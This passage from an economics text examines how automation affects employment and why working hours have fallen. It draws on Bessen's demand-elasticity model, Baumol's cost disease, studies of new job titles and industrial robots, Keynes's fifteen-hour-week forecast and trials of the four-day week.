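Whether automation cuts jobs in the industry that automates depends heavily on its customers, like the sales of the car plant that raised its output from 20 cars an hour to 30. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets this out in two equations. If *A* is output per hour and competition keeps the price *p* equal to the labour cost of a unit, then *p* = *w* ÷ *A*, where *w* is the hourly wage. If buyers want the quantity *D*(*p*) at that price, the industry needs:

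L = D(p) ÷ A

The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If ε is 0.5, a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 0.5 per cent. With a constant elasticity and steady wages, a doubling of productivity halves the price and multiplies sales by 2^ε. Each unit takes half the labour, so total labour in the industry changes by a factor of:

2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε − 1)

The industry needs 29 per cent less labour if the elasticity is 0.5, the same amount if it is 1, and 41 per cent more if it is 1.5.

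For most of the nineteenth century, American cotton mills took on more workers as they became more productive. Output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth. In the twentieth century the industry shed nearly all of its workers. Mills that wove broad cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011, and employment in primary steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports explain some of the loss, mainly since the 1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

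He explains the reversal with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1844 that people put the same good to uses of very different value. When stone is expensive, they use it only where nothing else will do. As it gets cheaper, they also use it in place of brick, and then to pave roads. Suppose a town has uses for 1,000 yards of cloth, with values spread evenly from nothing to £10 a yard. People buy cloth for every use worth more than the price, and weavers earn £10 an hour.

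| Yards woven per hour | Price per yard | Yards sold | Hours of weaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | £8 | 200 | 160 |
| 2 | £5 | 500 | 250 |
| 5 | £2 | 800 | 160 |
| 10 | £1 | 900 | 90 |

At £8 most people want shirts they can't afford, so a price cut brings in many new buyers. At £2 they already have shirts and curtains, and another cut sells only a few more dishcloths. Productivity rises throughout, but employment rises and then falls. Bessen fitted a more realistic spread of values to American data for three industries and roughly estimated the elasticity at the start and end of each series. The last column applies his elasticities to a 10 per cent rise in productivity.

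| Industry | Year | Elasticity | Change in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 1810 | 2.13 | +11% |
| Cotton cloth | 1995 | 0.02 | −9% |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | +27% |
| Steel | 1982 | 0.16 | −8% |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | +73% |
| Cars | 2007 | 0.15 | −8% |

An older explanation is that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer. This fits the decline in cotton employment but not the earlier rise, since cotton was presumably as much a necessity in 1820 as in 1950. Prices also changed much more than incomes. American output per head grew about thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, while output per hour in cotton grew more than eight hundredfold. However, Bessen's model leaves out close substitutes, and new products can renew demand in a market that seemed saturated.

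The formula also assumes that people still do some of the work. If a machine does all of it, no amount of extra demand creates a job in that occupation. Such complete automation has been rare so far. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen finds only one, the lift operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. Some others, such as boarding-house keepers, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, and some, such as telegraph operators, because another technology made the service obsolete.

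### Baumol's cost disease

Most of the labour that mature industries no longer need has moved into services. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), William Baumol showed that this can happen just because productivity grows faster in some activities than in others. For example, a string quartet needs four players for the whole piece, however efficient factories become.

Suppose 90 people make goods and 90 cut hair, each producing one unit a day, and the public always wants equal numbers of goods and haircuts. If output per factory worker doubles, 60 factory workers and 120 hairdressers can produce 120 of each. After a second doubling, 36 factory workers and 144 hairdressers produce 144 of each, and after a third, 20 and 160 produce 160 of each. By then, 70 of the original 90 factory workers cut hair. Factory productivity doubled each time, but total output grew by 33 per cent, then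 20, then 11, because fewer and fewer people worked in factories.

The "disease" is the rise in prices. If factory wages rise with productivity, salons have to match them or lose their staff, so the price of a haircut doubles relative to goods at every step, even though hairdressers are no worse at their work. How far employment shifts again depends on buyers. If people responded to expensive haircuts by getting fewer of them and buying more goods, fewer workers would need to move.

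Recent American figures look much like Baumol's example. In *Economic Tectonics*, Azenui, Hlatshwayo and Spence (2025) divide the economy into a tradable part, such as manufacturing and finance, whose output can be sold across borders, and a non-tradable part, such as health care and hospitality, whose output mostly can't. Between 1998 and 2023, productivity roughly doubled in the tradable part, growing by nearly 3 per cent a year, but rose by only about 19 per cent in the non-tradable part, or 0.7 per cent a year. The non-tradable part had 77 per cent of all jobs in 2023. Some of the productivity gap may exist only because statisticians value much of health care and education at cost.

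Baumol's mechanism doesn't explain everything about the movement of labour. Bessen points out that in the nineteenth century productivity grew by 3 per cent a year in American cotton mills and by 2.3 to 2.6 per cent in grain farming. By Baumol's mechanism, workers should have moved from the mills to the farms, but they went the other way. Changes in demand mattered more than the difference in productivity growth.

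### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The task model depends on new tasks appearing, and the best source of evidence that they do is a reference book of tens of thousands of job titles that the US Census Bureau keeps for its clerks. When clerks repeatedly meet a job description that fits none of the titles, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions and removed titles that were only rewordings. The new titles include "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "conference planner" in 1990 and "technician, wind turbine" in 2010.

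"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production jobs. The Census Bureau publishes no count of workers by title, so the estimate assumes that workers are spread evenly across the titles in each occupation. If ten of an occupation's 200 titles are new, 5 per cent of its workers are counted as holding new jobs.

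In 2026 the same economists were able to check this using what people actually wrote on their census and survey forms. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers in 2011–2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. The old method would have given about one in three. The estimate of 60 per cent is therefore probably too high, though perhaps by less, since titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to attract workers. The direct count is conservative, because it required a closer match for new titles than for old ones. Even at 18 per cent, new work is a large part of the labour market. In 1950, 7.2 per cent of workers were in jobs introduced since 1930, a similar pace per decade.

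To find out where new job titles come from, Autor and colleagues used software to compare the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of the tasks workers perform in each occupation and of what the occupation produces. A patent that resembles the tasks probably automates them, like a 1976 patent for an automatic mail processor. One that resembles the description of the output probably augments the occupation by making its output better or more varied. One example is a 1999 patent on strengthening fingernails, and "technician, fingernail" joined the list of titles in 2000.

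Augmenting patents predicted new job titles and growing employment, while automating patents predicted shrinking employment and no new titles. The contrast is informative because the same occupations tend to get both kinds of patent. It also held when the researchers used only the variation in patenting that followed from breakthrough inventions two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that growing occupations simply attracted more inventors. The employment losses from automating patents appeared to be larger after 1980 than before, while the gains from augmenting patents did not grow. Autor and colleagues caution that their measure is too crude to settle this, but the pattern fits the weaker reinstatement that Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred from quite different data.

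Before 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has been mostly in well-paid professions, though for people without a degree it has increasingly been in low-paid personal and health services. A machinist's child who finds new work as a home health aide may well earn less than the parent did.

### Losses in one industry, gains in another

Counting job titles can't show whether the gains outweigh the losses. Autor and Salomons tried to add up both, using data on 28 industries in 19 countries from 1970 to 2007. They measured technological progress by growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that increases in labour and capital don't explain. A boom can raise both productivity and employment, so they replaced each industry's own productivity growth with the average for the same industry in the other countries. They used input-output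 tables to trace the effects on suppliers and customers.

Industries whose productivity grew faster lost jobs relative to others, but gains elsewhere made up for the losses. One standard deviation more productivity growth in an industry went with a change of −0.95 in its employment on the study's scale. For industries that buy from it, the corresponding figure was +0.97, presumably because cheaper inputs let them sell more. The two figures can't be compared directly because the researchers scaled the two measures of productivity separately. Higher incomes also raised employment, as each 1 per cent rise in the output of the rest of the economy went with about 0.6 per cent more employment in an industry.

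Labour's share of income did not recover in the same way. It fell in the industries that became more productive, and other industries did not offset the fall. So technology over these decades did not reduce the amount of paid work, but workers received a smaller share of what they produced each hour. However, total factor productivity covers every kind of improvement, from robots to better scheduling, so the study can't isolate the effect of automation.

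### Robots in towns and in countries

Industrial robots come closer to a pure case of automation, because firms buy them to weld, paint and lift in place of people. The two best-known studies use the same counts of robots by industry but reach different conclusions.

Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), compared 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They had no count of robots by area, so they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries. If a fifth of an area's workers made cars, and car makers installed ten more robots per thousand workers, the area's exposure was two per thousand. To avoid picking up problems specific to American industries, they relied on the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe. Relative to less exposed areas, one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.77 per cent and the share of people in work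 by 0.39 percentage points, a loss of about six jobs per robot.

*Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, compared industries across seventeen countries from 1993 to 2007. It found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth and lowered prices. It found no significant effect on total employment, though the share of low-skilled workers fell.

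Much of the disagreement arises because study designs differ in which effects they can detect. In a hypothetical country of ten towns with 10,000 jobs each, robots remove 100 jobs in one town and make cars cheaper. Car buyers then have more to spend, which creates eight jobs in every town. The robot town has lost 92 jobs and the others have each gained eight, so a comparison of towns shows a loss of 100, while the country has lost only 20. If cheaper cars had created twelve jobs per town, the country would have gained 20 jobs, but the comparison would still have shown a loss of 100. Acemoglu and Restrepo knew this and estimated the national effect with a model of trade between areas. Their estimate, 0.2 percentage points or about 3.3 jobs per robot, depends on how accurate that model is.

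A comparison of industries has the opposite weakness. When a car plant cuts its workforce, nearby cafés and shops lose customers. The study of towns counts the resulting job losses, but a study of industries records them under catering and retail, which have hardly any robots. Finding no significant effect can also mean that the data are too noisy to show a small one. The effect was probably small either way. American employers added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so even the pessimistic national estimate is a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the share of people with a job.

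Later studies suggest that the result depends on the country and on which workers are counted. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues applied the comparison of local areas to Germany, which uses many more robots per worker than the United States. Manufacturing lost jobs between 1994 and 2014, but business services gained about as many in the same areas. Most existing factory workers stayed with their employers and changed jobs within the plant, and the loss fell on young people whom the factories no longer hired.

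Studies of single firms give more favourable results, but the jobs gained at firms that adopt robots may be outweighed by losses elsewhere in the industry. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found in *Robots and Firms* (2021) that Spanish manufacturers which adopted robots raised their output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and employed about 10 per cent more people, while firms without robots shed jobs. *Competing with Robots* (2020), by Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo, shows the same pattern in France. Hours rose by about 11 per cent at firms that adopted robots, but an industry in which adoption was 20 percentage points higher lost about 3 per cent of its jobs, because the adopters took business from their rivals.

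### Slow growth as a rival explanation

The historian Aaron Benanav thinks that economists who worry about automation are looking at the wrong half of the arithmetic. His *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020) starts from the hours identity, with jobs in place of hours and growth rates in place of levels:

employment growth ≈ output growth − growth of output per worker

If a country's factories raise output by 6 per cent a year and productivity by 5 per cent, employment grows by about 1 per cent a year. If output growth later falls to 1 per cent and productivity growth to 3 per cent, employment shrinks by about 2 per cent a year, even though productivity is rising more slowly than before. Benanav argues that this is roughly what happened to manufacturing in the rich countries after the early 1970s. As one country after another built up export industries, world markets became crowded,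 prices fell and firms invested less. Services could not replace manufacturing as the main source of growth, because their productivity rises too slowly. In his view, mass unemployment seldom follows, because few people can afford to go without a wage and they take insecure or badly paid jobs instead. He therefore doesn't take rising hours as evidence of strong demand for labour.

The pace of productivity growth supports Benanav. If machines were replacing people at record speed, output per worker should be rising just as fast. Azenui and colleagues find that American productivity growth instead slowed across a broad range of industries after the 2008 financial crisis, while manufacturing employment rose slowly.

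Yet slow productivity growth can't rule out displacement, because the task model also predicts it if firms install so-so technologies. And the identity doesn't explain why output grew slowly. Bessen's example of cloth buyers suggests one reason other than crowded export markets. People may buy few extra goods because earlier automation has already made them cheap. Weak output growth would then be partly a delayed effect of automation rather than an alternative explanation.

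Evidence also suggests that output alone doesn't determine employment. In *Dynamics of Output and Employment in the U.S. Economy*, Basu and Foley (2011) used American data from 1948 to 2010 and found that a given amount of extra growth has brought fewer extra jobs since the mid-1980s. Part of the reason is that accountants infer output from incomes in finance and some other services, so measured output can grow without anybody needing more staff. A measure that leaves these industries out follows employment more closely. But the link also weakened in goods production, which Basu and Foley associate with the spread of production across borders.

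They also describe an old regularity, named after the economists Petrus Verdoorn and Nicholas Kaldor, in which faster output growth speeds up productivity growth because larger markets allow more specialisation and more learning on the job. If that is right, weak demand holds back both jobs and productivity, and the two terms on the right of Benanav's identity are not independent. Benanav's account explains the general weakness of manufacturing employment better than accelerating automation does. The evidence on patents and robots helps more to explain why particular occupations shrank while others grew.

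### Why new jobs need not be necessary jobs

New tasks have kept people employed, but a new job shows only that somebody would pay for the work. If the labour requirement is the work needed to produce the basket of goods and services Americans bought in 1940, it does not include designing passenger jets. Automation did save hours on that basket, and people then spent those hours on something else.

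In the 2026 study, only about a third of employment in new work was in job titles that Autor and colleagues linked to new technology. The rest, such as conference planners and drama therapists, reflected changes in taste, income and the age of the population. Many such titles don't describe a new activity. People served wine in restaurants long before "sommelier" entered the list in 2010, but too few specialised in it for the Census Bureau to notice.

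Governments can also create new work. Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary from a research centre at MIT, reports on counties where the American government had factories built for the Second World War. By 1950 the share of workers in new kinds of jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher there than in similar counties, with no difference in 1940. This work was needed because of the war, not because labour had been saved.

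Other new jobs do help to produce things that households already bought in 1940. A wind turbine technician helps to supply electricity, and the hours spent on repairs are part of the labour now needed to produce it. The job of cybersecurity analyst, a title from 2018, is harder to classify. Companies badly need these analysts, but only because other people spend their working days trying to break into company systems.

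## How far working hours have fallen, and why

New tasks help explain why employers still want so much labour. But people could have responded to rising productivity by working fewer hours, and John Maynard Keynes expected them to.

### What Keynes forecast

Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) early in the Great Depression. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. He thought the struggle for subsistence might be over, or nearly over, by then if there were no important wars and little population growth.

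Keynes thought people were so used to working that everybody would need to do some work to be contented, and he suggested sharing out what was left in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". Fifteen hours was his guess at how much work would satisfy that habit, not a figure he calculated from the growth he predicted. He also distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs puts them above others. He wrote that absolute needs might soon be met, but relative needs might be insatiable.

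His growth forecast has held up well. A fourfold rise in a century requires growth of 1.4 per cent a year, and an eightfold rise requires 2.1 per cent. Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025), in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, estimate that European output per hour grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1950 to 1990, which nearly quadrupled it in forty years. Output per head also grew a great deal, though more slowly because hours fell.

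His forecast of working hours has been inaccurate. *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (Huberman and Minns, 2005) puts the full-time week in Britain at 47 hours in 1929. In 2000 it was 42 hours for men and 39 for women.

Keynes's two forecasts were also hard to achieve together. By the hours identity, if the same share of people work, but for 15 hours a week instead of 47, output per hour must rise 25-fold for output per head to rise eightfold. That requires growth of 3.3 per cent a year for a century. At 2.2 per cent a year, the American rate since 1947, output per hour would rise about ninefold over the century. People working fifteen hours a week would then be 2.8 times as rich as in 1930, below the lower end of Keynes's range.

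### The record since 1870

Huberman and Minns collected figures for fourteen countries, eleven of them in Europe. For the years before 1913 they relied on a survey of firms that the US Department of Labor published in 1900.

| Annual hours per worker | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 | Change, 1870–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 | −55% |
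| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 | −54% |
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 | −40% |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 | −39% |
| Australia | 2,792 | 2,214 | 2,186 | 2,023 | 1,837 | 1,797 | −36% |
| Average of 14 countries | 3,131 | 2,750 | 2,230 | 2,132 | 1,874 | 1,627 | −48% |

Much of the fall came between 1913 and 1929, when the average full-time week shrank from 57 hours to just under 48. It has fallen by only about ten more hours since. Days off increased more steadily. Between 1870 and 2000, annual holidays rose from 16 days to 36 for European workers and from 4 to 20 for Americans.

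The series covers full-time production workers up to 1938 and everyone with a job from 1950, so some of the later decline comes from the spread of part-time work. For Denmark in 2000, the old and new methods give results 161 hours apart.

Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, measured hours per head of population instead of per worker. Across 25 countries in Europe, the Americas and Asia, plus Australia, hours per head fell by 0.46 per cent a year between 1870 and 1998. At that rate they halve in 150 years. The earliest figures are extrapolations for every country except Britain, but the decline after 1950, when the data are better, was nearly as fast at 0.40 per cent a year.

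The United States does not fit this pattern after the Second World War. From 1950 to 2013, annual hours per American aged 15 to 64 show no significant trend. The working week kept getting shorter, and hours per worker outside farming fell by about 0.2 per cent a year from 1970 to 2015. But a growing share of adults took jobs, mainly because more women did paid work. In a group of 100 adults, the total is 2,400 hours a week whether 60 people work 40 hours each or 75 people work 32. Canada's record is much the same. Boppart and Krusell expect American hours per head to fall again, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis, if participation stops rising.

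Working hours differ widely between countries. In 2023 the average worker put in more than 2,000 hours in Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica, and less than 1,400 in Germany and Denmark, according to the OECD's *Cross-country comparisons of labour productivity levels*. Within Europe, the Netherlands had the shortest working week in 2025, at 31.9 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU working hours decline in a decade of shorter weeks across sectors* (2026). Managers across the EU worked 40.6 hours a week, longer than the 31.8 hours worked by people in elementary jobs, who are paid less per hour.

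Small gaps in working hours between countries mean little, because statistical offices measure hours differently. Some ask people how long they worked, which tends to give higher figures than starting from contracted hours and adjusting for leave and overtime. The OECD therefore warns users of its *Average annual hours actually worked* to compare trends rather than levels.

### Hours over a lifetime

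People now start work later in life and often retire earlier, which annual hours per worker don't measure. An American who worked from 14 to 65 at the average annual hours of 1900 would work about 150,000 hours in a lifetime, while one who worked from 20 to 62 at the average of 2000 would work about 79,000. That is a fall of 47 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for annual hours alone. The ages are illustrative, but the annual hours are those of Huberman and Minns. Many women, however, now do far more paid work over their lives than their great-grandmothers did.

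Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, argue that hours have fallen almost entirely because the young and the old work less. Americans aged 20 to 59 averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900 and average about the same today, if people without jobs are counted as working zero hours. Men in that age group now work less and women more, and in many regions the two changes cancel out. Women's additional work partly replaced unpaid housework, which none of these figures include.

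Boppart and Krusell had concluded that schooling and an ageing population could not explain the American decline. Time spent on schooling rose by less than two hours a week per person between 1900 and 2005. To test the effect of ageing, they held the hours of each age group at their 2005 level and let only the size of the groups change, which made little difference. But that test assumes that people of 65 always worked as little as they did in 2005, so it can't detect earlier retirement and doesn't contradict Gethin and Saez.

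So whether paid working time has fallen depends on whose time we count. The average job takes far fewer hours than it did in 1900, and the average person works for fewer years. But a typical couple in their forties may well do as much paid work between them as a couple did in 1900.

### Income and substitution effects

Economists usually explain the fall in hours by higher pay. A weaver who earns £10 an hour and works 50 hours a week has £500 to spend. If pay doubles to £20 an hour, 25 hours of work will buy the same goods. Being richer gives the weaver a reason to want more of most things, including free time. This is called the income effect. But an hour off now means giving up £20 instead of £10, which is a reason to work more. This is called the substitution effect. If the weaver settles on 45 hours and £900, the income effect has slightly outweighed the substitution effect.

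Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly an extra pound loses value to the weaver as spending rises. Suppose the weaver keeps working 50 hours after the rise and spends twice as much. The last hour of the week now earns twice as many pounds. If an extra pound is worth exactly half what it was, the last hour is worth the same as before, and the weaver has no reason to change. If an extra pound is worth less than half, the last hour is no longer worth working, and the weaver cuts back.

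For decades, most models of the whole economy assumed that the effects cancel exactly, because American hours per head were flat after 1950. Boppart and Krusell asked what preferences would instead make hours fall at a steady rate while productivity grows at a steady rate. They proved that, under the usual assumptions about how people weigh the present against the future, satisfaction in each period must be a power function of:

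c × v(h × c^(ν/(1−ν)))

Here *c* is consumption, *h* is hours of work, and *v* is a function that decreases as the quantity in its brackets increases. The number ν (the Greek letter nu) must be less than 1. If ν is zero, the expression becomes c × v(h), the older assumption under which hours stay constant. If ν is above zero, people find an hour of work more burdensome the more they consume.

Suppose productivity grows by a factor γ each year. Hours then grow by a factor γ^(−ν), which is a decline when ν is positive, and consumption grows by γ^(1−ν). The quantity in the brackets stays the same:

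γ^(−ν) × (γ^(1−ν))^(ν/(1−ν)) = γ^(−ν) × γ^ν = 1

The decline can continue at a constant rate because rising consumption makes each hour of work more burdensome, and hours fall by just enough to offset the added burden.

With productivity growth of 2 per cent a year and ν = 0.2, hours change by a factor of 1.02^(−0.2) = 0.996 each year, a fall of about 0.4 per cent. At that rate they halve in roughly 175 years. Consumption grows by 1.6 per cent a year. By the time hours have halved, productivity has risen 32-fold and consumption 16-fold. Starting from 47 hours in 1930, the working week would fall to Keynes's fifteen hours in about 2218. Boppart and Krusell conclude that Keynes was "wildly off quantitatively" but right about the direction.

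The yearly gain in free time is tiny when productivity grows slowly. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) reports that output per hour in 2024 rose by 2.2 per cent in the United States and 0.2 per cent in the European Union. With ν = 0.2, that growth would shorten a forty-hour week by about ten minutes in the United States and one minute in the European Union.

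### Did people choose shorter hours?

The theorem identifies the preferences that would lead people to cut their hours steadily if they could choose them freely. It can't show that people did choose their hours freely, because almost any steady decline would fit some value of ν. It also models a single representative person who decides how long to work but not whether to take a job, even though participation kept American hours per head from falling.

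The late nineteenth century is a better test, since unions were weak and few laws limited hours. Huberman and Minns find that between 1870 and 1900 a 10 per cent rise in men's wages was associated with a working week about 1 per cent, or 35 minutes, shorter. Later comparisons of countries show broadly the same pattern. Boppart and Krusell find that, among 21 countries, hours fell more between 1955 and 2010 where productivity grew faster, with South Korea the main exception. *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2018) reports that adults, including those without jobs, work an average of 28.5 hours a week in poor countries and 19.0 in rich ones.

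However, Gethin and Saez find only a weak link between income and working hours in data for 160 countries. Hours per adult are lowest in poor and rich countries and highest in between. France, South Africa and Afghanistan all have short hours, while Madagascar, Vietnam and China have long ones. After Gethin and Saez account for school attendance and pension coverage, income no longer predicts how much young and old people work. They infer that governments' decisions matter, not wealth. But rich countries can afford more schooling and pensions, so wealth may still be the underlying cause.

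The burst of reductions after 1913 is hard to explain by individual choice. With ν = 0.2, productivity would have had to rise 2.4-fold in sixteen years to bring hours down from 57 to 48. Andreescu and colleagues estimate that world productivity grew by only about 1.9 per cent a year between 1910 and 1950. Politics did change quickly. More men had the vote, unions had grown, and the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, promoted the eight-hour day as a common standard. Belgium had begun to limit the working week after it gave all men the vote in 1893.

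Andreescu and colleagues therefore call the link between productivity and hours "political". They point out that most of the worldwide reduction took place between 1860 and 1980, when the labour movement was strongest. In Britain, hours had risen between the 1770s and the 1840s, when factory workers had little power to resist. Low wages and a decline in average height suggest that many households then had little money for extra goods, although some historians think people worked longer because there was more to buy.

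They note that the hours of self-employed people have moved in the same direction as those of employees, and attribute this to social norms and institutions. But self-employed people have no employer to bargain with, so their shorter hours are at least as easy to explain by the income effect.

The two accounts are largely compatible. A factory runs one schedule for everybody, so a weaver who would give up some pay for a shorter day usually can't arrange it alone. Higher wages may have made most workers want shorter hours, while unions and laws determined when they got them.

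### Why Americans work longer than Europeans

In 1973 the average American worker put in 7 per cent more hours a year than the average German. By 2000 the difference was 28 per cent. The American economist Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that taxes were the reason. If an hour of work is worth £20 to an employer and the government takes 40 per cent, the worker keeps £12. If it takes 60 per cent, the worker keeps £8, so taking an hour off means giving up a third less pay.

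A tax also makes people poorer, though, which leads them to work more (the income effect). The argument is strongest if the government returns the money as pensions, benefits and free services. People then have roughly their old income, but still earn less from an extra hour.

People work less in countries with higher taxes on labour, and hours also tend to fall when a country raises such taxes. *Global Working Hours*, a paper by Gethin and Saez, reports that government transfers explain only part of this link. The link disappears once Gethin and Saez control for regulations on working hours and the share of workers in formal jobs. This is evidence against taxes as the main cause, but it isn't conclusive, because the countries with high taxes are mostly the ones with strict regulations, which makes the two effects hard to separate statistically.

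Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote argued in 2005 that unions and labour regulation explain most of the gap. Differences in time off support their argument. By 2000 Germans had 42.5 days of holiday and Americans 20, and Huberman and Minns calculate that this accounts for 45 per cent of the difference in annual working time, the length of the week for only 5 per cent, and participation for the rest. European laws guarantee paid leave, while American federal law requires none. Huberman and Minns also find that more unionised countries had shorter weeks between 1970 and 2000. But workers who value time off may be more likely to join unions and vote for such laws, so the institutions could partly reflect what people wanted.

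The law can reduce working hours by making overtime more expensive as well as by banning it. Suppose ten employees on £20 an hour each work four hours of overtime a week, and the law requires time and a half. Those forty hours cost £1,200, whereas one extra employee could work them for £800. The firm then has a reason to hire someone instead, unless recruitment and training would cost more than the firm would save.

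Government action helped shorten the working week quickly in the 1930s, but hours soon rose again. France legislated a shorter week, and its average fell from 48 hours in 1929 to 39 in 1938. In the United States, where the government mostly urged employers to share out work, the average fell from 48 hours to 37 over the same period. Policy was not the only cause, because the Depression had also reduced the demand for labour. By 1950 the average week was back up to 45 hours in France and 42 in the United States.

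Huberman and Minns think that the gap began long before modern taxes and welfare states. Comparing countries at the same level of income, they find that the French working year in 1950 was about 30 per cent shorter than the American one around 1910. But the eight-hour day had spread in the forty years between those dates, and in 1950 Americans worked slightly fewer hours than the French. The difference therefore reflects the period as much as the two countries. Holidays are better evidence of an old divide, since Europeans already had more than twice as many days off as Americans in 1870.

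Huberman and Minns suggest that the gap arose from the distance between home and work. Cities in North America and Australia were less crowded, so workers could live near their jobs and lost little time by going in every day. Suppose a worker spends two hours travelling each day and works 48 hours a week. Working six days requires twelve hours of travel, while working five longer days requires ten. Someone who lives near work saves almost no time by working fewer days. Early habits then became rules. European unemployment insurance covered people on short time, which made it easier to share work in a recession, while the American, Canadian and Australian schemes largely excluded them. Huberman and Minns describe the argument about distance as speculation, and it is hard to see why distance would make the gap widen after 1973.

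They also doubt that a policy which shortens hours in one country would do so in another where attitudes to work have developed differently. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses the history of New Zealand to dispute both their method and this conclusion.

### Working to keep up with others

Keynes's relative needs may be another reason why hours have not fallen further. Suppose ten families want the five houses near a good school. If one family works five extra hours a week, it can outbid a neighbour. If all ten work the extra hours, prices rise and the same five families may get the houses, but everyone has five fewer hours of free time. As in the contest between lobbyists, all ten might prefer a rule limiting everyone's hours, but none would gain by cutting back alone.

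If much spending is of this kind, people may work long hours to keep their place, so their hours are not evidence that they prefer the goods to the time. Samuel Bowles, one of the economists who counted guard labour, and Yongjin Park developed a version of this idea in which workers try to match the consumption of a richer group. Linda Bell and Richard Freeman gave a different reason why inequality might lengthen hours. When pay differs greatly within a workplace, a promotion is worth more, so workers have more reason to put in the long hours that may lead to one.

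The historical evidence for these ideas is mixed. Huberman and Minns find that in the late nineteenth century, wider pay gaps within an occupation went with longer hours in the United States and Canada. They went with shorter hours in Britain, Belgium, Denmark and Italy, and had no relation to hours in France, Germany and three other European countries. Inequality may matter more where people have a real chance of moving up, as many North American workers then did, but the theory fits the data only with that extra condition.

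Pay can also lag behind productivity, which leaves workers with less income to exchange for free time and so weakens the income effect. Jericho reports that in Australia, productivity rose by 43 per cent and real hourly wages by 41 per cent in the twenty years before 1991. Since then, productivity has risen by 56 per cent and real hourly earnings by 42 per cent.

### Trials of the four-day week

Since about 2020, groups of employers have tested whether they can cut hours without cutting pay. In the largest British trial, in 2022, 61 organisations with about 2,900 employees shortened their hours for six months. Many closed for one day a week or gave staff a day off each week. When the trial ended, 56 organisations kept the shorter hours. Revenue hardly changed at the participants that supplied figures.

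*Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues, 2025) combined results from six-month trials covering 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries. Afterwards, staff reported less burnout, more job satisfaction, and better mental and physical health. Staff at twelve companies that kept their normal hours reported no comparable improvement.

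These results are good evidence that employees at such organisations like a shorter week at full pay, but weaker evidence about output. The employers volunteered, presumably because they expected to manage with shorter hours, so a hospital ward or an assembly line might do much worse. The trial did not assign organisations to the shorter week at random, and its comparison group was small. Employees knew what the trial was for and had a strong reason to report that it was going well, since a bad result could end their extra day off. Six months is also too short to tell whether people can keep up a faster pace.

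Revenue is a poor measure of output because it depends on prices and on orders customers placed earlier. To produce as much in four days as in five of the same length, people have to produce 25 per cent more per hour. Some offices may achieve that at once by dropping pointless meetings, but a whole economy would need about ten years at the long-run American rate of productivity growth.

### How much was taken as time, and how much as goods

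Over the last two centuries, people have taken most of the gain from higher productivity as goods rather than free time. Andreescu and colleagues estimate that between 1800 and 2025 world output per hour rose 24-fold, while annual hours worked per head fell 38 per cent, from about 1,300 to 800. Output per head therefore rose 15-fold.

They describe this as using 35 to 40 per cent of the rise in productivity for leisure. That is correct as a share of the output people could have had. With unchanged hours, they would have had 24 times the output of 1800, and they gave up nine of those 24 parts, or 37.5 per cent, for free time. But the share of each year's productivity growth that went into shorter hours was much smaller. Output per hour grew by about 1.4 per cent a year and output per head by 1.2 per cent, so about 0.2 points, or 15 per cent of the growth, went into shorter hours. In Boppart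 and Krusell's model, with ν = 0.2, that share is 20 per cent.

Countries have divided productivity gains differently between income and free time. Output per hour is now nearly the same in the United States, Germany, France and Sweden, at about €55 to €60 after adjusting for prices. American output per head is 20 to 30 per cent higher than in the three European countries, and Andreescu and colleagues attribute the whole difference to longer hours. They also find that, across the world, hours have responded less to productivity since 1980 than before. Unions have become weaker, which fits their political explanation. But an extra hour off is probably also worth less to someone who works 40 hours a week and has paid holidays than it was to someone who worked 60 hours and had none.

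## Whether household machines reduced unpaid work

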